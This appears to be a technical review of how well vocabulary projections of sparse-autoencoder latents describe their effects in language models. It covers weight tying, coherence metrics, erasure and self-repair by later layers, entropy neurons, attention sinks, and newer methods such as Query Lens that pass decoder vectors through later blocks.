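In a tied model, one vector, $w_{\text{bank}}$, both represents "bank" as an input and scores it as an output. Early in the model, the stream at the word "bank" may still consist largely of this vector, so an SAE can reconstruct it well with a latent that detects "bank" and has a decoder vector close to $w_{\text{bank}}$. If the decoder vector is exactly $w_{\text{bank}}$ scaled to length one, and we ignore the gain, the score of token $t$ is

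$$s_t = \frac{w_t \cdot w_{\text{bank}}}{\lVert w_{\text{bank}} \rVert} = \lVert w_t \rVert \cos(w_t, w_{\text{bank}})$$

The score of "bank" is the full length of its row, so another token can score higher only if its own row is long enough to make up for a smaller cosine. The list will therefore probably start with "bank", followed by tokens like "Bank", "banks" and "banking". But the model will rarely write "bank" straight after "bank", and is more likely to continue with "account" or "robbery". The list therefore describes the input that activates the latent fairly well, but is a poor guide to the output.

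The projection correctly describes the direct effect. The latent raises the logit of "bank", just as the token's embedding does, and later layers have to cancel or outweigh this before the model can predict something else.

The same thing can happen with whole activations. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. Both models tie their embeddings, which may be the reason, although Belrose and colleagues don't make that connection. Tying doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-2 also ties its embeddings and the logit lens rarely returns the input token after its earliest layers.

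Cho and colleagues found that for latents active on only one word and its variants, the top token in the vocabulary projection was also the top activating token 89% of the time, compared with 12% for other latents. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these one-word latents were in layer 0. Cho and colleagues support their method of finding such latents by noting that the decoder vectors align with both the embedding and the unembedding. But the method found almost none in models where these two matrices are separate, so nearly all of the latents must come from models that use the same matrix for both, which makes the two alignments a single piece of evidence.

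In an untied model, the list for the same "bank" latent would probably look random. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.012 between each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B. A decoder vector close to the input vector for "bank" would therefore have no particular tendency to promote "bank". GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models don't.

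Lopardo and colleagues found that tying the embedding and unembedding matrices made early layers harder to read, even though the stream then starts out in the unembedding's own space. Even with a trained tuned lens, predictions at the input layer were about 9.2 bits from the final output in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. They attribute this to the shared matrix getting about 70% of its training signal from its output role over the first 1,000 steps, which left early layers with embeddings better suited to scoring outputs. The evidence is limited, because there is only one training run of each kind and the two runs used different versions of the dataset. But it suggests that a tidy early list in a tied model doesn't mean the model is close to a prediction.

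### Coherence by layer in Gemma and Llama

Liu and Deng used only the weights to measure how the coherence of token lists changes with depth. They computed two lists for each latent. The output list is the usual vocabulary projection of the decoder vector. The input list comes from multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix, and it contains the tokens whose embeddings would activate the latent most.

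They started with 23 possible measures of coherence and kept three:

- **Levenshtein similarity** measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. For each pair, it takes the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divides it by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from one. "Cold" and "colder" are two edits apart, so they score 0.67. The final value is the average over all pairs.
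- **Cosine similarity** is the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, so it can also detect related words with different spellings.
- **Top-100 entropy** measures how evenly the scores are spread. It applies a softmax to the 100 highest scores and computes $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, which is close to zero if one token dominates and 4.61 if all 100 are equal.

None of the three measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng used each measure's median at a single layer as the cut-off for every layer. For output lists, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model; for input lists, it was an early layer. They call a latent "semantic" if it meets all three cut-offs. By this definition, 24.0% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B have coherent output lists, averaged over layers.

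These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Each cut-off is the median at one layer, so half of that layer's latents pass each test by construction, and between none and half can pass all three. When Liu and Deng use the 25th percentile instead of the median, about 50% of Gemma's latents pass all three, and with the 75th percentile about 10% do. The pattern across layers is much more stable, and its rank correlation with the original pattern stays at or above 0.95 throughout that range.

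They also checked the classification against a language model, Llama 3 70B. For each model and type of list, at each of eight layers, they gave Llama the top five tokens of 1,000 latents that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three, and asked whether each latent's tokens shared one coherent meaning. Llama's answers matched the classification about 92% of the time, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample left out latents that passed only one or two tests, which are probably the hardest to judge. Llama was given only the tokens, so its answers confirm that the lists are coherent but not that they describe what the latents do.

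In both Gemma models, the share of coherent output lists is high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again near the end. The share of coherent input lists follows a similar pattern. This is expected if the embeddings are tied and each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are similar. In Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.8, though it drops to about 0.55 in early layers.

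In Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied input and output embeddings, the share of latents with a coherent output list starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The share with a coherent input list is very high at first but becomes negligible about a third of the way through the model. The two shares cross around layer 11, where fewer than 1% of latents have a coherent list of either kind.

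The simplest explanation is that early latents in both models mostly detect particular tokens, as the "bank" latent does. In Gemma, tying makes these tokens appear in the output list as well as the input list, which produces the left side of the U. In Llama, they appear only in the input list. If so, Gemma's output lists are mostly misleading in early layers and mostly weak in middle layers, while Llama's are weak from the first layers until well into the model.

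However, Llama and Gemma differ in more than tying. Llama's SAEs have twice as many latents as Gemma's and were trained with a different method, and Cho and colleagues found that SAEs from different families can give quite different results even on the same model. Training the same kind of SAE on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B would be a cleaner test of the effect of tying.

### Removing latents with coherent lists

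Liu and Deng also tested whether coherent output lists predict an effect on the model's output. They sampled 100 latents with coherent lists at each of 16 layers. For each latent, they took the text that activates it most strongly and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the latent to zero and measured the change in the next-token logit of the first token on its list. For comparison, they measured the change in the same token's logit after removing a latent that was active at the same position but had failed all three tests. The table shows the median size of the change and how often the coherent latent had the larger effect.

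| Model | Layer | Coherent latent | Matched latent | Coherent latent had larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 96% |
| | 15 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 92% |
| | 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| | 25 | 1.23 | 0.05 | 97% |
| | 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| | 35 | 3.46 | 0.05 | 100% |
| | 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| | 18 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 96% |
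| | 20 | 2.25 | 0.08 | 97% |
| | 22 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| | 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| | 26 | 3.60 | 0.13 | 96% |
| | 28 | 4.02 | 0.10 | 94% |
| | 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

The medians range from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for matched ones, so the first token on a coherent list is clearly related to the latent's effect. But ablation measures the total effect. When Liu and Deng remove a latent at layer 5, the input to all 36 later layers changes, and the resulting changes in their outputs contribute to the 1.36. At layer 40 only one layer remains, so most of the 7.13 is probably direct. Measuring how much of the effect is direct at layer 5 would require holding the outputs of all later blocks fixed.

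The choice of matched latents also exaggerates the contrast. Liu and Deng matched them on the length of the decoder vector, to within 5%, but not on activity. The coherent latent is at its peak in a text chosen for that purpose, while its partner only happens to be active there, so ablation probably removes a much smaller vector for the partner. The test also uses the coherent latent's top token for both, so it doesn't measure how much the partner affects the tokens on its own list.

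The table is less informative about early layers. Llama's results start at layer 16, so they don't cover the layers where its output lists are almost all incoherent. In Gemma's early layers, a large change in a logit can still make little difference to what the model writes. If the model gives "bank" a probability of 0.01% after the word "bank", a latent that raises its logit by 1.36 increases the probability to only about 0.04%. The figures are also absolute values, so they don't show whether removing the latent raised or lowered the logit.

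The effect at layer 5 is much larger than the average of 0.02 that Cho and colleagues found in early layers of Gemma 2 2B. The choice of text probably explains more of this gap than the difference in model size. Cho and colleagues averaged over every position in their sample where a latent was active, even weakly, and let increases and decreases cancel.

### What the other latents do

Most latents don't have a coherent output list, and Liu and Deng looked for signs that some of these latents direct attention instead. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and each earlier one, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best. Liu and Deng passed every decoder vector through the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer, which gave each latent a query and a key for that head. The dot product of one latent's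 query and another's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, estimates how strongly a position where the first latent is active would attend to a position where the second is active.

A latent counted as a query specialist if, after a softmax over all possible keys, its ten best-matching keys received over 95% of its attention in at least one head. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. Key hubs, which receive more than 25% of the attention on average from their ten strongest queries, were much rarer, at 6% in Gemma and 1% in Llama. These percentages come from a simulation in which all the latents in the dictionary compete for attention, whereas only a small fraction are active at once in real text.

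Ablations on real text support the classification. When Liu and Deng removed a query specialist, the attention pattern of the predicted head typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a matched latent. For key hubs, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37, although the changes were small. Liu and Deng again did not match the latents on activity, so these ratios are probably too high too.

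In Gemma, latents without coherent lists have somewhat higher attention scores than latents with them in most layers, and they are more common among the highest-scoring latents. The two groups' scores overlap a good deal, so an incoherent list isn't enough to identify a latent that directs attention. Gemma's attention scores also peak in the middle layers, where coherent output lists are least common.

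In Llama's early layers, the latents with coherent input lists can have higher attention scores than the rest, but almost none of the latents there have a coherent output list. A latent in these layers may activate on a particular word and influence the next layer's attention, and its ten promoted tokens would show neither.

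## What does the projection leave out?

For a small change in a latent's activity, we can write down exactly what the vocabulary projection misses by skipping the later blocks.

### One factor for each later block

Suppose that a latent's activity $a$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that the residual stream at that position changes by $\varepsilon d$. The next block takes the stream as input, and its output changes by approximately $\varepsilon J d$. Here $J$ is the block's Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. The block adds its output to the stream, so the change in the stream is now

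$$\varepsilon d + \varepsilon J d = \varepsilon\,(I + J)\,d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. The following block receives this change and multiplies it by a factor of its own. Let $U$ be the unembedding matrix with the gain folded in, and hold the scale $\sigma$ of the final normalisation fixed. If $n$ blocks follow the latent, its full first-order effect on the logits is

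$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, U\,(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,d$$

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for SAE latents without the normalisation. If $\sigma$ also varies, RMSNorm contributes one more factor, which removes the part of the change that points along the final stream.

Multiplying out the brackets separates the direct effect from everything else. For a latent with one layer after it, the two blocks are attention ($J_A$) and then the MLP ($J_M$):

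$$U(I + J_M)(I + J_A)\,d = U d + U J_A d + U J_M d + U J_M J_A d$$

| Term | Path to the logits |
|---|---|
| $U d$ | Straight to the unembedding |
| $U J_A d$ | Through the attention block |
| $U J_M d$ | Through the MLP block |
| $U J_M J_A d$ | Through the attention block, then the MLP block |

The vocabulary projection is the first term, which comes from taking $I$ in every bracket. Each further block doubles the number of terms, so ten later layers, which contain 20 blocks, give $2^{20}$ terms, or about a million. One is the projection, 20 pass through a single block, 190 through two, and the rest through more.

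Most of the terms may be tiny and many may cancel, so the projection doesn't necessarily capture just a millionth of the effect. Multiplying $d$ by one bracket at a time computes their sum in only 20 steps. The difficulty is that a block's Jacobian depends on the stream it receives, so the product is different for every text, whereas $Ud$ is always the same. Query Lens evaluates the product on sample texts. The Jacobian lens averages it over prompts and positions, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses this lens to read directions as words.

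### A "Paris" latent that favours "France"

Suppose a latent directly adds 1.0 to the "Paris" logit and nothing to the "France" logit. In response to the latent, a later MLP block lowers the "Paris" logit by 0.7 and raises the "France" logit by 2.0.

| | "Paris" | "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +1.0 | 0 |
| Response of the later MLP | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| Total effect | +0.3 | +2.0 |

"Paris" is at the top of the latent's list. The latent's direct effect multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "France" by $e^{1.0}$, or 2.7, but its total effect multiplies the odds of "France" against "Paris" by $e^{1.7}$, or 5.5. The latent does raise the logit of "Paris", as the list indicates, but it raises the logit of "France" most.

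If the MLP lowers "Paris" by 1.3 instead, the total effect on "Paris" is −0.3. The latent now lowers the logit of the token that ranks highest in its projection, although its decoder vector and the unembedding haven't changed. Because the MLP's response depends on the text, the same latent could raise "Paris" in one sentence and lower it in another.

### Later blocks that erase earlier output

The −0.7 is an example of erasure, in which a later block reads what an earlier one wrote and adds a negative copy of some or all of it. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that models do this to free up space in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. They measured how much of an attention head's output $b$ was still in the stream $h$ at later points with the ratio

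$$\frac{h \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block were writing in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the first head's output from the information that these six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the first head, and didn't just happen to point the other way.

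Direct logit attribution is the same calculation as the vocabulary projection, applied to a component's output on a particular text. Janiak and colleagues showed how erasure can make its results misleading. They picked tokens that the first head's output promotes and wrote prompts that those tokens naturally complete. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct logit attribution assigns part of that difference to the head. The head's attribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with input from unrelated texts, but the same replacement drastically changed the results for the other heads with high attribution on these prompts. The first head evidently promotes "bottom" over "top" whatever the prompt is about, and the third layer then removes most of the head's output.

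This is one head in one small model, chosen because its output disappears so completely. On a sample of the model's training text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two tokens.

There is evidence that partial erasure is common in much larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tend to write in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine between their contributions is typically between −0.15 and −0.3, whereas two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B would have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training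 and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the size of a layer's contribution, because a negative cosine doesn't prove that one layer is responding to the other. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. They then used the next layer's Jacobian $J$ to see which parts of the contribution it removes. For a unit vector $v$, let $\lambda = v \cdot Jv$ be how much the layer adds along $v$ for each unit of $v in its input, so that $1 + \lambda$ remains after the layer. For the fifty directions that made up the largest share of the earlier layer's contribution, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and +0.5, which means the next layer cancels some directions and makes others about 50% larger.

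A latent with $\lambda = -1$ would lose its entire direct effect within one layer. It could still affect the output, because the layer may write in other directions in response, as the MLP does with "France". The fifty directions account for just over 15% of the variance in a contribution, so most of it may behave differently.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidates and that the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might keep only "million". They haven't tested this directly, but if it's right, it would be a problem for token lists, because an SAE trained on one layer's residual stream can't distinguish content that will last from content that the next layer is about to remove. The projection gives a token list for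 both kinds of latent.

The amount of erasure also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers clearly oppose each other at a line break, compared with 7.6 at "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation tend to be near the high end.

The GPT-2 and Phi models don't show the pattern. Researchers did much of the early work on SAE token lists in GPT-2 small, so they may have seen less erasure between neighbouring layers than they would have in a newer model. GPT-2 does have some erasure, though. The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* reports ablations of SAE latents in which a few strongly active latents persist through the model, and it identifies layers that add or remove them.

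### Later blocks that compensate for an ablation

Later blocks also respond when a latent is removed, and they sometimes compensate for the removal. Removing the latent to see whether its top tokens lose probability is therefore an imperfect check of its token list.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the change from the replacement was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

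Two changes in later layers partly made up for the removal of an attention layer. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which tended to lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

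McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from repair. A component contributes $x$, which normally equals a value $u$ set by the input. The rest of the network adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$.

$$\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With erasure, $y$ is always 0, and with repair it is always $u$, so removing the component makes no difference in either case. Under erasure, the tokens in a token list gain nothing even when the latent is active, but under repair the list correctly shows what the latent contributes in normal use, and the ablation is misleading.

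The same behaviour can look like repair when the MLP has only stopped erasing the latent's effect. In the example with +0.3 for "Paris", removing the latent also removes the MLP's −0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this "anti-erasure" and trace part of it to small sets of MLP neurons. In Llama 7B, for example, a single neuron in the final MLP block often made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of a removed attention head. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

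Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads rather than whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They still found compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the head's direct effect on a given token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head. Sometimes later components compensated by more than the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

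Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which scales up the remaining logits when removing a head shortens the residual stream. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, this rescaling offset roughly 30% of the effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the ratios behind it varied so widely that they clipped them to between 0 and 100%.

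The 2026 results from Patrawala and colleagues are partly consistent with this. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer wrote in the missing direction, most strongly in early layers. They caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. An SAE latent is also much smaller than a layer or a typical head, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for latents.

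### Directions the unembedding barely reads

A latent can also change the model's confidence without favouring any token, as entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and some SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B do. Suppose $Ud$ is zero for every token, but the latent's contribution doubles the length of the final stream, which halves all the logits. If the top token led the next by 2 logits, its lead falls to 1, and it goes from being 7.4 times as likely as the next token to 2.7 times as likely.

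Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models. In Llama 2, the neurons changed the model's confidence but rarely its top token. One apparent use is hedging when a text starts to repeat an earlier passage. The model tends to predict that the repetition will continue, and entropy neurons make that prediction less confident, which limits the loss if it is wrong.

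In earlier layers, a latent that writes to directions with little direct effect on the logits can also act through later blocks that use those directions. The sizes of a latent's vocabulary scores are a better clue that it writes to such directions than its top tokens are. If a residual-stream latent's scores are spread much more narrowly than those of other latents in the same dictionary, it probably writes mostly to these directions. A dashboard that shows only the top tokens leaves out this spread.

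### Effects at later positions

A latent's list covers only the token immediately after the position where the latent is active. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can't directly affect the prediction at any other position, because its contribution reaches other positions only through attention heads. A latent that is active on a person's name could have its main effect fifty tokens later, when a pronoun refers to that person.

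The head also changes the direction of what it carries. If a later position gives weight $\alpha$ to the position where the latent is active, then, ignoring normalisation and any change in the attention weights, the head adds

$$\alpha\, W_O W_V\, a\,d$$

to the later position, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. To find the tokens that this contribution promotes, we would have to project $W_O W_V d$, which can give a completely different list from $d$. Each head gives its own list, and $\alpha$ depends on the text.

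A latent may also change the attention weights. In 88% to 98% of the pairs in Liu and Deng's ablations, removing a key hub changed the attention from later positions more than removing a matched latent did. However, attention weights can change without much effect on the next token.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) shows the effect on predictions more clearly. Cancedda used singular value decomposition to find the 5% of directions to which Llama 2's unembedding is least sensitive, and called anything written there "dark". In the 13B model, an early MLP block writes a very long, almost completely dark vector at the first position of every text. Later heads use that position as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no position holds useful information, so the spare attention goes to a position whose content will do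 little harm. The last few layers then erase the vector.

Cancedda found that removing the dark part of the stream at the first position alone made the model's predictions much worse. Swapping it between texts at all the other positions had no comparable effect. In one test, the model was given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. When Cancedda removed signals from directions that both the embedding and the unembedding read weakly, the model continued with strings such as "the E, the S". When Cancedda instead removed a band of directions but kept the darkest 5%, the model wrote fluent sentences about the size and strength of grizzly bears.

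A latent that represented this dark vector would have a nearly arbitrary token list, but removing the latent could spoil the prediction of every later token.

### What the direct reading still supports

The projection gives the direct effect exactly when the normalisation scale is held fixed. McGrath and colleagues derive this for whole layers, and the same algebra applies to a latent, up to the SAE's reconstruction error. They also note that every change in the logits is ultimately the direct effect of some component. In the "Paris" example, projecting the MLP's response would correctly give −0.7 and +2.0. A full account of the latent therefore needs the direct calculation, applied to the responses of later components as well as to the decoder vector.

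The projection also needs no text. The total effect changes with the context, so summarizing it as a single list of tokens requires choosing some texts and deciding how to average over them. Liu and Deng argue for starting from the weights because activating examples show when a latent is active but not what it changes. A list from the weights gives a specific prediction that an ablation can test, even for a latent with no known activating examples.

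The projection leaves out less as the latent gets closer to the output. With one layer remaining, it omits three of the four terms, and after the last block it omits only changes in the normalisation scale. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that including later blocks generally helped more for latents further from the output. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that the earliest layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers had almost no indirect effect.

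For a latent in the last few layers, a coherent list with large scores is good evidence about which next tokens the latent favours. In the middle of the model, such a list still shows which tokens the latent's own contribution favours, but it is only a hypothesis about the total effect and may even get the sign of that effect wrong for a given token. At any depth, a latent with an incoherent list may still have an effect through a later block, at another position or on the model's confidence.

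## Can the indirect effects be added to the token list?

Anyone with the model can calculate how its later blocks respond to a latent, so we could pass the decoder vector through those blocks and unembed the output. Two methods from 2026, Query Lens and the Jacobian lens, do this, but they differ in how they combine the blocks' responses across texts.

### Query Lens, one block at a time

Lee and colleagues think of a latent as a query to which the later blocks respond. They run the model on sample text, record the residual stream, and carry the decoder vector forward from the latent's layer. If $u$ is the vector so far, starting with $d$, each block updates it to

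$$u \leftarrow u + Ju$$

where $J$ is the block's Jacobian on that text. After the last block, they multiply $u$ by the unembedding matrix and keep the 25 tokens with the highest scores. Nobody has to write out $J$, because automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients in training, gives the final $u$ in a single pass through the later layers.

In the five-token model, the early latent has decoder vector $d = (0, 0, 1)$, and a later MLP block moves the third entry to the second position. The response $Jd$ is therefore $(0, 1, -1)$. Adding it to $d$ gives $(0, 1, 0)$, so Query Lens puts "dog" at the top of the list instead of "the".

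The sample text consists of 1,024 × 32 tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Lee and colleagues also drew three separate samples for GPT-2 small. On average, the tokens common to all three lists made up 89% of the tokens that appeared in any of them, the same overlap as if each list of 25 had one token of its own. They conclude that the list is a property of the latent, not of the sample. But a list that pools more than 32,000 positions can be stable even if the latent's effect varies widely between positions.

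An input-side version finds which input tokens would make the latent more active by working backwards from the encoder vector, through the earlier blocks, to the input embeddings. Since a token can only be replaced by another whole token, this version scores each candidate by how well the change in embedding from the current token lines up with the direction that would raise the latent's activity. It uses the latent's value before the activation function, because the gradient after that function is zero when the latent is inactive.

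### How many of the promoted tokens it finds

Lee and colleagues tested both versions on SAEs for the residual streams of GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 270M, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of GPT-2 and from four layers of each of the other models.

For the output test, they amplified each latent after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded how far every token moved up the model's ranking. They used two strengths for each latent, chosen to change the next-token distribution by fixed amounts. The 25 tokens that rose furthest are the target, and a method's score is the share of them that appear in its list of 25.

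The baselines include the plain vocabulary projection, the tuned lens, and two methods that run the model with the latent's activation changed. One compares the logits with and without the latent's normal activation, and the other, TokenChange, fixes the activation at a high value.

| Output score (%) | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
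| Tuned lens | 12.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Removing the latent | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| TokenChange, best of three strengths | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Query Lens scores highest for all four models. It also beat the plain projection on five more SAEs and on transcoders for three sizes of Qwen3. The gains are clear for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M, but for the other two models in the table the 95% intervals overlap. TokenChange comes close when its strength suits the model, and it did slightly better than Query Lens on the transcoders for Qwen3 4B. Unlike TokenChange, Query Lens doesn't require choosing a strength.

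Even so, Query Lens misses most of the target. At its best score, 15.2%, it finds about 4 of the 25 tokens that amplifying the latent promotes most. For Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3, it finds between 2 and 3. These scores are still far above chance, since 25 random tokens would match about 0.05% of the target in GPT-2.

Some of the misses may occur because the test measures promotion by the rise in a token's percentile rank. A token already among GPT-2's 500 most likely can rise by at most one percentile point, so the target consists mostly of tokens that started out unlikely. If a latent turns a plausible next word into the most probable one, that word probably won't be in the target, even if it is at the top of the token list.

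On the input side, the gains are much larger. The score here is the share of a latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in the list. Projecting the encoder vector directly onto the input embeddings scores 7.8% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other models. Carrying it back through the earlier blocks raises this to 39.3% in GPT-2, 21.8% in Gemma 3 270M, 14.1% in Gemma 3 1B and 21.7% in Qwen3. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found no benefit from projecting the encoder vector instead of the decoder vector, perhaps partly because their projection left out the earlier blocks.

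### Where the later blocks help

For the output side, Lee and colleagues compared three calculations at different depths, using another SAE on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The middle column includes only each block's response to the original decoder vector and leaves out paths through two or more blocks.

| Layer | Plain projection | Single-block responses added | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
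| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Including the later blocks raises the score more than fourfold at layer 7, but only to 4.6%, or fewer than one token in 20. At layer 22, including them makes the list worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the Jacobians vary with the text and each additional block in a path compounds that variation. Near the output, the indirect effects are small, so the noise outweighs the gain from including them.

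The single-block version did at least as well as the full calculation at every layer, so it is a sensible default for about the first two-thirds of the model. Picking the best of the three calculations for each latent would raise the score by another 1.3 to 3.2 points, but this requires running the test first.

### From fragments to forestry

The lists often look much better. For latent 4209 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the plain projection gives fragments such as "ried", "stru" and "gie", a row of angle brackets and "soDeliveryDate", with " biologist" and " ecology" among them. The Query Lens list has " forestry", " deforestation", " forests", " WWF" and " zoo". GPT-5-nano, which rated lists from 0 to 10 for how well their tokens fit one theme, gave the first list 3 and the second 9. The average rating was higher with Query Lens for all four models tested, rising from 4.9 to 6.0 for GPT-2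 and from 5.1 to 7.0 for Qwen3.

These ratings don't show that the new lists are correct, because GPT-5-nano saw only the tokens. Later blocks amplify some directions more than others, so passing a random vector through them might also make its token list more coherent. The control for coherent lists should therefore pass its random vectors through the same Jacobians.

Steering examples are better evidence, although Lee and colleagues chose theirs as illustrations. The Query Lens list for a latent in layer 2 of GPT-2 includes " Linux", " FreeBSD", " cryptographic" and " crypto". When they amplified this latent, one continuation mentioned "Linux tools" and another "the crypto game market". The second uses "crypto" in a different sense from the one most of the list suggests, so even in this example the list doesn't quite indicate the subject of the text, though it includes the word.

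### Why the tuned lens doesn't help

In the output test, the tuned lens did no better than the plain projection, although it improves predictions from whole activations. Poor training doesn't explain this, since the tuned lenses for these four models reduced the KL divergence from the final predictions by 42% to 76% compared with the logit lens.

Lee and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. Training fits the lens's matrix to whole residual streams, in which many latents are active together, but here the matrix is applied to a single decoder vector, which has a different length and structure. A latent that is usually active alongside others may contribute to the final prediction only in combination with them, and the matrix can't separate its contribution from theirs.

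The lens's bias is another problem. Lee and colleagues score tokens with $U(A_\ell d + b_\ell)$, where $U$ is the unembedding and $b_\ell$ is the bias. The term $Ub_\ell$ is the same for every latent in the layer, so, like the bias of the final normalisation, it can only make the token lists of unrelated latents more alike.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that, in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens mainly because of its bias. The tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in those layers, and without the bias its predictions were almost the same as the logit lens's. If this also holds in smaller models, applying the tuned lens to an early-layer decoder vector amounts to the plain projection plus a list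 of tokens that is the same for every latent in that layer.

### Does each layer read through its own channel?

Query Lens also gives each later layer's response separately, which led Lee and colleagues to propose the Subspace Channel Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer responds only to the part of a decoder vector that lies in the layer's own small set of directions, called a channel. A layer would then barely respond to a latent whose decoder vector lies outside the layer's channel.

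To test this, they took 1,000 decoder vectors from each layer of GPT-2 small and computed how every later layer responded to each one. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they fitted a matrix that predicts the response from the decoder vector using only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. On decoder vectors not used in the fitting, the predictions accounted for 57% of the squared length of the responses.

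They then measured the overlap between the 64-dimensional spaces of different matrices, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random spaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.08. Matrices for the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57, and matrices for different later layers 0.15. The overlap declined as the later layers got further apart.

However, the experiment compared the column spaces of the matrices. If $r = Wd$ is a layer's response, the column space of $W$ contains the directions the layer writes in, and the row space contains the directions it reads. The experiment therefore shows that each layer writes its responses in a characteristic set of directions, whichever layer the latent came from. This is compatible with the hypothesis, but comparing row spaces would test it more directly.

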